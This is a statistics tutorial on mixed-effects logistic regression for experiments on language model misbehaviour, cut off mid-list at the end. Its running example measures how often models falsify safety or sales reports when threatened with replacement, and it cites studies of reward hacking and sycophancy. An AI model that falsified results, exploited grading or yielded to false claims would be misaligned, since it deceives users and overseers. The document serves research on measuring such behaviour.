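# Crossed random effects for scenarios and models in language model misbehavior experiments

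## Scenarios, language models and repeated runs: the structure of the data

Mixed-effects logistic regression with crossed random factors is a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes that fall into overlapping groups. Psycholinguists adopted this family of methods in the 2000s for experiments in which many participants respond to the same set of words. Researchers now also use it to study language model misbehavior. In these experiments, several language models work through several written scenarios in which they could lie, cheat or flatter a user. The experimenter changes one feature of the prompt, such as a threat, and counts how often the misbehavior occurs with and without it. The statistical problem is to judge whether the difference would hold for other scenarios and other language models.

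### An example experiment

Suppose a team wants to know whether a threat makes language models more likely to report false results. It writes 20 scenarios, such as filling in a safety inspection log or preparing a sales report. In all of them, the honest result misses a target and a false one would be easy to enter. Each scenario has two versions, identical except for one sentence in which the operator threatens to replace the system if it misses the target. The presence of that sentence is the manipulated factor. The team gives both versions of every scenario to six language models. Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the team samples 50 responses, or runs, for every combination of scenario, language model and version. There are 20 × 6 × 2 = 240 combinations, or cells, which gives 12,000 runs.

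The data form a table with one row per run, a layout that statisticians call the long format. Four invented rows might look like this:

| Scenario | Language model | Threat | Run | False report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (inspection log) | C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 (inspection log) | C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 (inspection log) | C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 (sales report) | C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the outcome, 1 for a false report and 0 for an honest one. Its average over a set of rows is the rate of false reports, p, but logistic regression works with the odds, p/(1 − p), and their logarithm, the log-odds. If false reports occur in 10% of runs without the threat, the odds are 0.10/0.90 = 0.111 and the log-odds are −2.20. If they occur in 25% of runs with the threat, the odds are 0.25/0.75 = 0.333 and the log-odds are −1.10. The odds ratio is 0.333/0.111 = 3, and the difference in log-odds is 1.10,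 the natural logarithm of 3. The same odds ratio would raise a scenario's rate from 50% to 75%, or from 1% to about 3%. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a regression can add up the contributions of threat, scenario and language model without predicting a rate below 0% or above 100%.

### Why 12,000 runs are not 12,000 pieces of evidence

With 6,000 runs with the threat, 6,000 without and a baseline of 10%, an ordinary test of two proportions would find a difference of little more than one percentage point significant at the usual 5% level. The test assumes that each run is independent evidence about the threat. But the 300 threatened runs of the inspection log share one text, and if its wording happens to encourage falsification, all 300 are affected. Similarly, the 2,000 runs of language model C share the same training. For a claim about new scenarios and new language models, the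 team has a sample of only 20 scenarios and six language models.

In *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) explain the point with a pet-food trial. For 28 days an expert feeds a cat one recipe in the morning and another in the evening. The cats eat an average of 92.9 grams of the first recipe per meal and 107.2 grams of the second, and a t-test on the 56 meals gives p = 0.09. But only seven cats took part, which weakens the case for the second recipe because seven cats are weaker evidence about cats in general than 56 would be. Each cat ate both recipes, however, which helps because the analyst can subtract its general appetite. A cat may also prefer one recipe, and allowing for such preferences can weaken the evidence again. A scenario with a high rate of false reports in both versions is like a cat with a large appetite, while one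 in which the threat works unusually well is like a cat with a strong preference.

The loss of information can be large. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) reports an experiment on reward hacking, in which a language model earns its score by exploiting the grading instead of solving the problem. Each condition has 360 runs, with 40 runs per problem, five from each of eight language models. The usual correction divides the number of runs by a "design effect", 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of runs per problem and the ICC, or intraclass correlation, measures how alike two runs of the same problem are. The design effect was about 13.1, which implies an ICC of about 0.31, so the 360 runs carried about as much information as 27 independent ones.

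With the same ICC, the 6,000 runs per condition in the example would carry about as much information as 64 independent runs. Sampling 500 runs per cell instead of 50 would leave that figure at about 64, because more runs add no scenarios. The correction is too pessimistic in one respect, since it applies to the rate within a single condition and the team wants the difference between conditions. Anything that raises a scenario's rate equally in both versions cancels out of that difference, but variation in the threat's effect across scenarios does not.

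Clustering this strong also occurs outside reward hacking. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy in language models that also take images, reuses each question under five kinds of user pressure. Differences between questions accounted for about 45% of the variance on the log-odds scale.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists ran into the same difficulty with words. Edmund Coleman raised it in 1964, and Herbert Clark made it famous in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell the thought experiment behind it. Suppose that people handle nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter draws nouns and verbs at random, tests a group of participants on them, and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. A second experimenter draws different words and finds an equally significant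 advantage for verbs. Each result holds for its own list of words and would replicate with new participants, but neither supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general, because both differences arose by chance from which words were drawn.

Clark complained that researchers generalized over participants but forgot to do so over words. They treated an effect that varies from sample to sample as fixed. A fixed effect is a coefficient that the analyst estimates for its own sake, such as the average effect of the threat in the example. A random effect is the deviation of one member of a sample, such as the amount by which the inspection log lies above the average scenario. The team has no special interest in the inspection log, which represents all the scenarios it might have written.

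Whether to treat a factor as fixed or random depends on what the analyst wants to generalize to. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random because its conclusions are meant to apply to all the items and wordings a researcher could have drawn. It treats language models as fixed, on the grounds that researchers usually pick them deliberately and do not want to generalize to a population of them. Misbehavior researchers often do want to generalize to such a population, but they disagree over whether a handful of language models is enough to do so.

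Clark's remedy had to suit the computing of his day. Researchers could average each participant's responses over words and test the effect across participants, which gives F1. They could also average each word's responses over participants and test the effect across words, which gives F2. Clark proposed combining these into min F′ = F1 × F2/(F1 + F2), which accounts for the sampling of both participants and words. According to Barr and colleagues, many researchers thought min F′ too strict. The convention became to accept a result if F1 and F2 were each significant.

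The flaw in that convention was known almost from the start. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson (1976) simulated experiments and counted false positives, that is, effects declared where none existed. In extreme cases, F1 and F2 each produced false positives at ten or more times the nominal rate, and requiring both to be significant did not keep the rate down to its nominal level. The simulations also gave some support to the critics of min F′, which was very conservative when words differed little from one another or when participants differed little in their response to the treatment. A team that tested the effect of a threat once across scenarios and once across language models, and required significance in both, would be following the F1 and F2 convention and would face the same problem with false positives.

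### Crossed random effects

Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, replaced the two tests with one regression that contains random effects for both participants and words. This had been difficult because most textbooks and programs dealt with nested groups. One factor is nested in another when each of its levels occurs within only one level of the other, as pupils belong to one school. Two factors are crossed when their levels occur in combination with each other. In the example, scenarios and language models are crossed because the team ran every language model on every scenario. They would be nested if the team had written a separate set of scenarios for each language model.

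Experiments on language models can also contain nesting. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which examines how chatbots respond to users with delusions, turns are nested within conversations, and conversations within simulated personas. The paper uses the term "crossed random intercepts" for persona and conversation, although the data it describes are nested. If every conversation has its own label, the software fits the same regression either way.

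Baayen and colleagues take apart a made-up data set to show what the random effects do. Three participants each decide whether three letter strings are words. Before each string they see another word, at either a long or a short interval. The average response time is 522.2 milliseconds at the long interval, and the short interval reduces it by 19. Participant 1 is 26.2 milliseconds faster than average and gains 11 milliseconds less from the short interval. Word 1 draws responses 28.3 milliseconds faster than average. The prediction for participant 1 and word 1 at the long interval is thus

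522.2 − 26.2 − 28.3 = 467.7

and at the short interval

522.2 − 19 − 26.2 + 11 − 28.3 = 459.7.

The recorded times were 466 and 475. The remainder is noise, and in the second time it made this participant look slower on this word at the short interval, contrary to both the average and the participant's own tendency.

The deviations of 26.2 and 28.3 milliseconds are random intercepts because they shift a participant or a word by the same amount in both conditions. The deviation of 11 milliseconds is a random slope because it changes the size of the effect. In the example experiment, the inspection log has a positive random intercept if it draws more false reports than the average scenario, and a positive random slope if the threat raises its log-odds of a false report by more than average. The word data contain no slopes for words because Baayen and colleagues constructed them so that the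 interval had the same effect on every word. A team with 20 scenarios of its own cannot assume that the threat has the same effect in each one.

The regression estimates the variance of the deviations rather than a separate coefficient for each one, and the software calculates the individual deviations afterwards. The variance matters for generalization because it indicates how different the next scenario could be. When the outcome is 0 or 1, the regression adds the deviations on the log-odds scale instead of in milliseconds.

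### The argument in language model evaluation

Ball, Chen and Herley retold Clark's argument because they had found the same problem in GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They asked it to count how often one word appears in a list, with 500 runs per condition. On lists of 20 words, it was right 48.2% of the time when the list came after the question and 76.2% of the time when the list came first. An evaluator who tested only the first wording would have reported the usual margin of error for 500 runs, about 4.4 percentage points either way, even though a trivial change in the prompt moved accuracy by 28 points. The accuracy figures are out of date, but anyone who tests a single wording can still make this mistake, because the margin of error covers only the variation that the experimenter sampled.

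The same reasoning applies to runs. According to *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), treating a single response as typical of a prompt is a version of the fallacy, because an apparent effect of the wording may be sampling noise. Fifty runs per cell largely solve this problem, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 20 scenarios.

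A published conclusion can depend heavily on how the data are grouped. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark for which they turned 100 grade-school mathematics questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 language models they tested did worse on the variants, which they took as a sign that language models lack genuine reasoning. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the test on 20 of these language models and fitted a logistic regression for each, with a random intercept for every template. The change from originals to variants was significant for eight language models. After correction for the 20 tests, it was significant only for phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, whose accuracy fell from 60.0% to 39.7%.

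The templates differed widely in difficulty. For phi-2, the standard deviation of the template intercepts was 2.48 on the log-odds scale. With this spread, a language model that solves the average template half the time would solve one that is a standard deviation harder about 8% of the time, and one that is a standard deviation easier about 92% of the time. Averaging over very easy and very hard templates also pulls the raw odds ratio toward 1. For phi-2, the raw percentages give an odds ratio of 0.44, while the regression, which compares answers within a template, gives 0.23.

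These results do not rule out a real decline in the other language models. Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20, and with only 100 original questions the estimates are imprecise. For gemma-2-27b-it, the largest of them, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.14 to 1.81. But the 19 declines are not independent evidence, because all the language models answered the same questions. If the variants happen to be harder than the originals, accuracy will tend to drop in all of them. Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contain larger numbers, which may make them harder. Allowing for this removed the significant decline in half of the eight cases.

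They fitted a separate regression to each language model, so templates are a random factor but are not crossed with language models, and there is no estimate of the average decline across language models. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of how mathematical ability carries over from one human language to another, uses a single regression. It has random intercepts for the template, the language model, the language model's family and the human language, among others. A further term lets each language model do better or worse in a particular human language than its general ability and the difficulty of the problems would predict.

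## The mixed-effects logistic regression, term by term

### The equation

One regression can take in all 12,000 runs of the threat experiment. Let x be 1 when the prompt contains the threat and 0 when it does not. For any given scenario and language model,

logit P(false report) = b₀ + b₁x + (S₀ + S₁x) + (M₀ + M₁x).

The logit of a probability is its log-odds. The fixed effects are b₀, the log-odds without the threat for an average scenario and an average language model, and b₁, the average effect of the threat. S₀ and S₁ are the scenario's random intercept and random slope, and M₀ and M₁ are the language model's.

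Suppose that b₀ is −1.39, which corresponds to a rate of 20%, and that b₁ is 1.10, an odds ratio of 3. The inspection log has an intercept of 0.9 and a slope of 0.5, and language model C has an intercept of −0.4 and a slope of 0.3. Without the threat, the log-odds for this pair are

−1.39 + 0.9 − 0.4 = −0.89,

a rate of 29%. With the threat they are

−0.89 + 1.10 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.01,

a rate of 73%. An average language model in an average scenario would go only from 20% to 43%.

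The intercept and slope of a scenario come from a joint normal distribution with a mean of zero. Singmann and Kellen (2019), in *An Introduction to Mixed Models for Experimental Psychology*, describe such a distribution with a matrix of variances and covariances. For the scenarios it is

```
σ²(S₀)               ρ(S)·σ(S₀)·σ(S₁)
ρ(S)·σ(S₀)·σ(S₁)     σ²(S₁)
```

and the language models have a matrix of the same form. The whole regression has eight parameters:

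| Parameter | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Log-odds of a false report without the threat, for an average scenario and language model | −1.39 |
| b₁ | Average effect of the threat on the log-odds | 1.10 |
| σ(S₀) | Standard deviation of the scenario intercepts | 1.2 |
| σ(S₁) | Standard deviation of the scenario slopes | 0.8 |
| ρ(S) | Correlation between a scenario's intercept and its slope | −0.3 |
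| σ(M₀) | Standard deviation of the language model intercepts | 1.0 |
| σ(M₁) | Standard deviation of the language model slopes | 0.6 |
| ρ(M) | Correlation between a language model's intercept and its slope | 0.2 |

The scenario intercepts have a standard deviation of 1.2, so without the threat, the rate of false reports is 45% in a scenario one standard deviation above the average and 7% in a scenario one standard deviation below it. The two slope variances sum to 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so the effect of the threat has a standard deviation of 1 across scenario-model pairs. Although the threat triples the odds on average, it would reduce false reports in about 14% of those pairs. The negative correlation between scenario intercepts and slopes means that the threat tends to raise the odds less in scenarios where false reports are already common.

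These eight parameters describe 52 deviations, two for each of the 20 scenarios and six language models. As Singmann and Kellen point out, a larger sample would add deviations but no parameters. The number of correlations, however, is r(r − 1)/2 for r random effects per group, so it rises quickly as more effects vary. If the team also varied the user's claimed expertise and included random slopes for the threat, the expertise and their interaction, it would have to estimate six correlations for scenarios and six for language models.

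Two further terms, W₀ + W₁x, can describe each pairing of a scenario with a language model. If language model C falsifies inspection logs more often than its own tendency and the scenario's average would predict, that pairing has a positive W₀. If the threat is also unusually effective there, W₁ is positive too. The team needs repeated runs to estimate these terms. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) makes the corresponding point that, with a single observation per participant and condition, researchers can't separate differences in the participants' response to the condition from residual error. With 50 runs per cell, the team can separate the pairing's effects from chance variation between runs.

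The logistic regression has no residual, as the course chapter *Mixed-effects logistic regression* notes. A regression for reaction times would have one, a noise term with its own variance. For a 0-or-1 outcome, the predicted probability p already fixes the variance at p(1 − p).

### The same regression in lme4

Many researchers fit these regressions with lme4, a free package for the statistical language R. The command for the equation above is

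```
glmer(false_report ~ 1 + threat
        + (1 + threat | scenario)
        + (1 + threat | language_model),
      data = runs, family = binomial)
```

The first line contains the fixed effects. In each pair of parentheses, `1` is the random intercept, `threat` is the random slope, and the name after the bar is the grouping factor. *Fitting linear mixed-effects models using lme4* (Bates, Mächler and colleagues, 2014) describes the bar as a special kind of interaction. The bar gives the threat a different effect in each scenario but treats those effects as random draws instead of unknown constants. Each crossed factor needs only its own term, with no special notation. The term for pairings of scenario and language model would be `(1 + threat | scenario:language_model)`.

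A single bar includes the correlation between intercept and slope, while a double bar sets it to zero, so `(1 + threat || scenario)` is short for `(1 | scenario) + (0 + threat | scenario)`. The double bar saves one parameter per grouping factor, but it makes the model's fit depend on where x has its zero point. A model that estimates the correlation fits equally well wherever that point is. Bates and colleagues illustrate this with a study in which 18 people slept three hours a night and took reaction tests each day. Reaction times rose by an average of 10.5 milliseconds per day, and the correlation between a person's starting level and rate of slowing was only 0.07. Counting the days from a slightly different starting point would have made that correlation zero. They therefore advise analysts to fix the correlation at zero only when the zero point of x has a real meaning.

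The same issue arises with a yes-no factor. Some analysts code the threat as 0 and 1, others as −0.5 and 0.5. If intercept and slope are uncorrelated under the first coding, the variance across scenarios is 1.2² = 1.44 without the threat and 1.44 + 0.8² = 2.08 with it. The double bar therefore forces the variance to be larger with the threat under the first coding, and equal in both versions under the second. There is no reason to expect more variation with the threat just because its absence is arguably a meaningful zero.

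Coding also changes the meaning of the estimates. Judd and colleagues code the two conditions as −1 and 1, which makes the slope half the difference between them, so a slope standard deviation of 0.8 in the threat experiment would appear as 0.4. They warn that with 0 and 1 the intercept variance describes only the condition coded 0. Comparing slope variances between two papers therefore requires checking how each coded the manipulated factor.

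The double bar removes the correlation only if the data table stores the threat as a number. If the table stores it as a category ("absent", "present"), `0 + threat` produces one deviation for each category and the software estimates a correlation between them, so the double bar adds a parameter instead of removing one. The release notes for version 2.0-1 of lme4 recommend writing `diag(1 + threat | scenario)`, which removes the correlations in either case. According to lme4's guide *Covariance Structures*, the resulting matrix has the variances on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

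*Mixed-effects logistic regression* gives an example from an experiment on sentence stress, with 382 recordings from 27 participants and 16 sets of sentences. The outcome was whether the speaker moved the stress away from a noun phrase. The experimental condition raised the log-odds of this by 3.77 on average. The slope for the condition had a standard deviation of 1.27 across sentence sets and practically zero across participants, so the effect would lie between 1.3 and 6.3 for about 95% of sentence sets. The equivalent result in a misbehavior experiment would be a threat that raises the log-odds of a false report in nearly every scenario, by amounts that vary widely between scenarios but very little between language models. With few groups, however, an estimated variance of zero can also mean that there were too few data to measure it.

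### How the software fits the regression

If the team knew all 52 deviations, it could calculate the probability of its data directly, by multiplying together p for every false report and 1 − p for every honest one. Since it does not know them, the software averages this product over all the values the deviations could have, and gives more weight to those that are more probable under the normal distributions. In symbols, the likelihood is

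L(b, Σ) = ∫ [∏ pʸ(1 − p)¹⁻ʸ] φ(u; Σ) du,

where y is the outcome of a run, the product runs over all 12,000 of them, u is the list of deviations and φ is their normal density. The estimates of the eight parameters are the values that make L as large as possible. Statisticians say that the random effects have been "integrated out".

For reaction times, this integral has an exact solution, because multiplying two normal curves gives another normal curve, whose area is easy to calculate. For yes-no outcomes, each factor in the product has the form 1/(1 + e^−η) or 1/(1 + e^η), where η is the log-odds. No formula gives the area under a normal curve multiplied by many such factors, so the software has to approximate the integral.

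By default, lme4 uses the Laplace approximation, which Ly, Christensen and colleagues explain in detail in *Fitting generalized linear mixed-effects models using lme4*. For a trial set of parameters, the software finds the deviations that maximize the expression under the integral. It replaces that expression with a normal curve of the same height and curvature at the peak and calculates the volume under the curve. An optimizer changes the parameters and repeats the calculation until the likelihood stops rising.

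A more exact method is adaptive Gauss-Hermite quadrature, which evaluates the expression at several points around the peak and takes a weighted sum of the results. It's practical when the integral splits into small pieces. Ly and colleagues give the example of a cattle disease in 15 Ethiopian herds. Each animal belongs to one herd and each herd has one random intercept, so the likelihood is a product of 15 one-dimensional integrals. With crossed factors, the integral doesn't split this way. Whether language model C makes a false report in the inspection log scenario depends on the deviations of both the model and the scenario. Language model C's other runs involve the other 19 scenarios, and these links eventually connect every deviation with every other. Five points in each of 52 dimensions would require about 2 × 10³⁶ evaluations. lme4 offers quadrature only for regressions with one grouping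 factor and one random effect per group, which also rules out random slopes.

The accuracy of the Laplace approximation depends on how much data each group has. For the cattle herds, Ly and colleagues found that the normal curves matched the true ones closely. They contrast this with a study of toenail infections that had only about 6.5 yes-no observations per patient, where the curves visibly differed and reliable results required quadrature. John Poe simulated 5,000 groups with 500 yes-no observations each and found almost no difference between the Laplace approximation and quadrature with up to 101 points. In *nAGQ*, a mailing-list reply to Poe, Bates (2024) called the approximation "more than adequate" for so many observations per group.

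The threat experiment has 600 runs per scenario and 2,000 per language model, so it is closer to Poe's simulation than to the toenail study. The comparison is imperfect because Poe's groups were not crossed, and a rare behavior provides far less information in the same number of runs. Poe also tried group effects whose distribution had two peaks. All the methods recovered that distribution equally badly because each assumed it was normal, and computing the integral more exactly doesn't correct that assumption.

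After fitting the regression, lme4 runs a Wald test, which divides b₁ by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. The test is only approximate. In the experiment on sentence stress, the difference between pronouns and full noun phrases had a p-value of 0.047 by the Wald test and 0.060 by the likelihood ratio test, which compares the likelihood of the data with and without the effect. Ly and colleagues regard intervals from repeated simulation of the fitted regression as more accurate than Wald intervals, but the simulation takes much longer.

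### How precisely the experiment measures the average effect

A simplified calculation shows where the uncertainty about b₁ comes from. For every pairing of a scenario with a language model, take the log-odds of a false report with the threat and subtract the log-odds without it. The intercepts S₀, M₀ and W₀ are the same in both versions and cancel, which leaves

D = b₁ + S₁ + M₁ + W₁ + sampling noise.

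The average of D over all pairings estimates b₁. With I scenarios, J language models and n runs per cell, this estimate includes three averages: one of I scenario slopes, one of J language model slopes and one of I × J pairing slopes. The variance of an average of independent draws is the variance of a single draw divided by the number of draws, so the scenario part of the variance shrinks only as I grows, the language model part only as J grows, and the pairing part only as I × J grows.

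The noise remains. A rate from n runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Near p, a small change in the rate changes the log-odds by 1/[p(1 − p)] times as much, which makes the variance of the log-odds about 1/[np(1 − p)]. There are two versions to compare and I × J pairings to average over. Altogether,

Var(b₁) ≈ σ²(S₁)/I + σ²(M₁)/J + σ²(W₁)/(IJ) + 2/[IJn·p(1 − p)].

Judd and colleagues reach the same conclusion about intercepts and slopes for ordinary psychological experiments. When participants take part in both conditions, the standard error depends on the variance of their slopes but not of their intercepts.

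For the threat experiment, with a rate of 20% in both versions and no variation in the pairing slopes, the terms are

0.8²/20 + 0.6²/6 + 0 + 2/(6,000 × 0.16) = 0.032 + 0.060 + 0.002 = 0.094.

The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 0.31. If the team ignored the slopes, only the last term of the variance would remain and the standard error would be 0.05. For an estimated odds ratio of 3, the 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 5.5 with the slopes and from 2.7 to 3.3 without them.

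The terms also show how to spend a larger budget. Each of the three doublings below costs 24,000 runs:

| Design | Standard error of b₁ |
|---|---|
| 20 scenarios, 6 language models, 50 runs per cell | 0.31 |
| Twice the runs per cell | 0.31 |
| Twice the scenarios | 0.28 |
| Twice the language models | 0.25 |

The threat's effect varies less across language models than across scenarios, but language models contribute the most uncertainty here because there are so few of them. The team could also use fewer runs, since 40 scenarios, 12 language models and five runs per cell would give a standard error of 0.23 with only 4,800 runs. Variation between pairings would matter little, because a standard deviation of 0.5 in W₁ would add only 0.25/120 = 0.002 to the variance.

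This linear approximation replaces the curve that relates rates to log-odds with a straight line and uses one rate for all cells, whereas real cells may range from 1% to 80%. It also treats the slope variances as known, although six language models give only a very rough estimate of the slope variance across models. The approximation is useful for comparing designs, but the standard error reported in a paper should come from the fitted regression.

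The limited benefit of extra runs has a close parallel in psychology. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, found that adding participants to a fixed set of stimuli raises power (the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size) only up to a maximum, which depends on the stimuli. If the true odds ratio for the threat were 2, the team's design would have a power of about 62% at the 5% significance level, and unlimited runs would raise it only to 63%. Unlimited scenarios with the same six language models would raise it to 81%, while unlimited language models with the same 20 scenarios would raise it to 97%. The number of language models therefore also limits power, and in this design it does so more than the number of scenarios.

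### Why pooled rates give a smaller odds ratio

The odds ratio from the regression compares the two versions of one scenario for one language model. An odds ratio calculated from the overall percentages is usually closer to 1. Suppose the threat raises the rate from 10% to 25% in one scenario and from 75% to 90% in another. The odds ratio is 3 in both. The average rate across the two scenarios rises from 42.5% to 57.5%, which gives an odds ratio of only 1.8. The difference comes from the curved relation between log-odds and percentages, not from bias in the design, since both scenarios appear equally often in each version.

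The same distinction arises in medical statistics when patients are measured repeatedly. The lecture slides *Will the real subject-specific odds ratio please stand up?* describe a trial that records three times whether each participant in an anti-smoking program has smoked. The coefficient for a given person is generally larger than the one for the whole population.

If all scenarios and language models have the same slope, the pooled coefficient is approximately

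b₁ / √(1 + 0.346V),

where V is the combined variance of the intercepts. The constant comes from the resemblance between the logistic curve and the cumulative normal curve. The two nearly coincide when one multiplies the log-odds by 0.588, and 0.588² is 0.346. An average of cumulative normal curves with normally distributed shifts is itself a flatter cumulative normal curve, which is why the coefficient shrinks.

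The two odds ratios for phi-2 in the mathematics study by Długosz and colleagues describe the same decline, and the formula accounts for the gap between them. The template intercepts have a standard deviation of 2.48, so V is 6.15 and the divisor is 1.77. The odds ratio within a template is 0.23, which has a logarithm of −1.47. Dividing that by 1.77 gives −0.83, the logarithm of the raw odds ratio of 0.44.

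With random slopes, V may differ between the two versions. Suppose that the threat has no average effect on the log-odds, that the baseline log-odds are −2.2, and that V is 1 without the threat and 2 with it. The threat would still raise the overall rate of false reports from about 13% to 16%. It increases false reports in some pairings and reduces them in others, but at a low baseline the rate has more room to rise than to fall. A test of b₁ could therefore correctly show no average effect on the log-odds even though the total number of false reports increases. The change in the overall rate may matter more than the odds ratio to someone who deploys these models, so a paper should report both.

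### Rare and never-seen behavior

Many kinds of misbehavior are rare, and rarity increases the standard error. When the rate falls from 20% to 1%, p(1 − p) falls from 0.16 to 0.0099, so each run provides about a sixteenth as much information about the log-odds. The noise term in the threat experiment then rises from 0.002 to 0.034 and the standard error from 0.31 to 0.35. At 0.1%, with about six false reports expected in each version, the standard error is roughly 0.65, and doubling the runs would reduce it to about 0.51. Adding runs therefore helps much more when the behavior is this rare than when it is common.

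Rare outcomes also limit how many parameters the data can support. In a comment on the draft by Ly and colleagues, one contributor suggests adding up p(1 − p) across trials instead of counting rows. For the cattle data this gives about 87 units of information, which the contributor considers enough for eight or nine parameters at most. The 12,000 runs of the threat experiment give 1,920 units at a rate of 20% but only 12 at a rate of 0.1%. By that rule of thumb, 12 units would support only one of the regression's eight parameters.

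A count of zero creates a different problem, because the log-odds of a zero rate are minus infinity. Suppose that a cell has no false reports in 50 runs without the threat and three in 50 with it. An analyst who computes log-odds cell by cell has to add a small number to the counts, and the result depends heavily on that number. Adding 0.5 to the counts of false and honest reports in both conditions gives an odds ratio of about 7, while adding 0.1 gives about 33. The regression avoids this arbitrary choice because it is fitted to individual runs and estimates the cell's rate partly from the other scenarios and language models.

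The coefficient b₁ has no finite maximum likelihood estimate if the behavior never occurs in one of the two versions of any scenario. Suppose there are no false reports in 6,000 runs without the threat and 600 in 6,000 runs with it. The likelihood keeps rising as b₀ falls toward minus infinity and b₁ grows toward infinity. Statisticians call this complete separation, and the troubleshooting guide for glmmTMB, another R package, lists it among the usual causes of a failed fit. The software may stop at a very large value of b₁ with an even larger standard error. The Wald test then finds no significant effect, even though every false report came from a run with the threat. A likelihood ratio test can still compare the regression with and without b₁, and a prior distribution can keep the estimate finite.

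Often, some language models misbehave and others never do. If language model F produces no false reports in either version, its 2,000 runs show that its baseline rate is low but contain almost no information about its slope. The regression therefore assigns it a slope close to the one predicted from the other language models' data. If only two of the six language models ever produce false reports, the sample for estimating the threat's effect is effectively two language models. With J = 2, the approximate standard error rises from 0.31 to 0.47. The regression summary may not show this, because it still counts six language models.

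The zeros also widen the distribution of the intercepts. With four language models that never misbehave and two that often do, it looks more like Poe's distribution with two peaks than a normal curve. The regression can fit all six only with a very large σ(M₀), and b₀ then describes an average language model unlike any of them. Dropping the four would make the fit more stable, but the result would apply only to language models that sometimes falsify reports. A team that drops them should say so and give the counts for all six.

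## Random intercepts only: a common practice and what it leaves out

Many published analyses leave the random slopes out of the regression. For the threat experiment, that reduces the equation to

logit P(false report) = b₀ + b₁x + S₀ + M₀,

or, in lme4, `false_report ~ threat + (1 | scenario) + (1 | language_model)`. The rate of false reports can still differ between scenarios and between language models, but the threat multiplies the odds by the same factor in all of them.

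### The case for leaving out the slopes

The shorter regression has four parameters instead of eight, and its results are easy to report as one odds ratio for the threat and one standard deviation for each grouping factor.

A regression with only random intercepts also usually converges, meaning that the fitting algorithm finds a reliable optimum. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, the regressions used 13,548 responses to 388 questions, with a random intercept for the question as the only random effect, and all converged without a warning. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) studies translation when a rule in the prompt conflicts with a word's familiar meaning. Two of its regressions had more terms, which let the effects differ by language model. Both gave singular fits, in which the software estimates some variance as zero or some random effects as perfectly correlated. The paper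 reports the version with intercepts, and the estimates from the other two are in a public repository.

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) is one exception. It analyzes 6,178 choices by 608 people about whether to chat with a partner, with a duration that varied from choice to choice. Here the intercept-only regression was the one with a singular fit, because people differed in their sensitivity to the duration but hardly at all in their baseline. Adding random slopes for duration greatly improved the fit (χ² = 1187.5 for two extra parameters).

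Convergence doesn't guarantee a correct p-value either. Długosz and colleagues checked their Wald tests by resampling whole question templates 2,000 times, and the two methods sometimes gave different results for significance even when the fit converged without a warning. One possible reason is that resampling templates captures how the effect varies across templates, which the intercept-only Wald test leaves out.

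Random intercepts for questions are especially useful when language models face different questions. *Talked Out of the Truth* keeps, for each language model, only the questions it answers correctly without pressure. This left 308 questions for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and 214 for Mistral-Small-4, with only 127 common to all five language models. Comparing raw sycophancy rates would therefore mix differences between the language models with differences between their question sets. The random intercepts adjust for how readily each question produces sycophancy.

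The best argument for using only random intercepts is that some studies don't need to generalize beyond the language models and scenarios they test. For example, a company may only want to know how a threat affects the three language models it uses, in the scenarios it has written. The only uncertainty that matters is then the noise between runs. But if the threat affects the three language models differently, a single odds ratio describes none of them well. The company would do better to estimate a separate effect for each one by adding a fixed interaction between threat and language model.

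### Sample code and the note beneath it

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, gives researchers a short piece of R code to copy. Its central line is

```
lmer(score ~ condition + (1 | session_id) + (1 | item_id), data = dat)
```

This is a linear regression for a numerical score, and each session is a separate conversation with a language model. According to a note beneath the code, the regression has only random intercepts, but random slopes may be warranted if the condition varies within sessions or items, and researchers should add them unless convergence failures require a simpler regression.

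Lin's worked example probably calls for one of these slopes. The language model reads a story that emphasizes either individualism or collectivism, then answers items about how it would handle ambiguous requests. If each session opens with one story, the condition is constant within a session, so a session slope can't be estimated. But if the same items follow both stories, the condition varies within items, and the note recommends an item slope. In a misbehavior experiment like the one with the threat, the condition varies within every scenario and every language model, so the note recommends slopes for both, a recommendation that anyone who copies only the code will miss.

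Regressions with random intercepts but no random slopes are common in other 2026 studies of language models. *Fair Like Us?* (2026), which compares human and language model judgments of fairness, has random intercepts for participants and scenarios. It cites Baayen and colleagues for the method, although their own example includes a random slope. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tests whether differences between language models persist with random intercepts for the prompt, the country, or each combination of the two. The estimates were stable across the three versions, so they don't seem to depend much on the choice of intercepts. However, none of the versions lets the difference between two language models vary from prompt to prompt.

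### Medical sycophancy in five language models

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, tested how often language models give in to a user's false medical claim. They took 500 questions from MedQuAD, a collection of consumer health questions with answers from US government websites, and paired each with a false claim that a physician had checked. They then varied four factors:

- the user's role: layperson, nurse, medical student or physician
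- the user's evidence: none, one fabricated source or several
- the timing of the claim: in the first message (single-turn) or as a challenge after the language model has answered (multi-turn)
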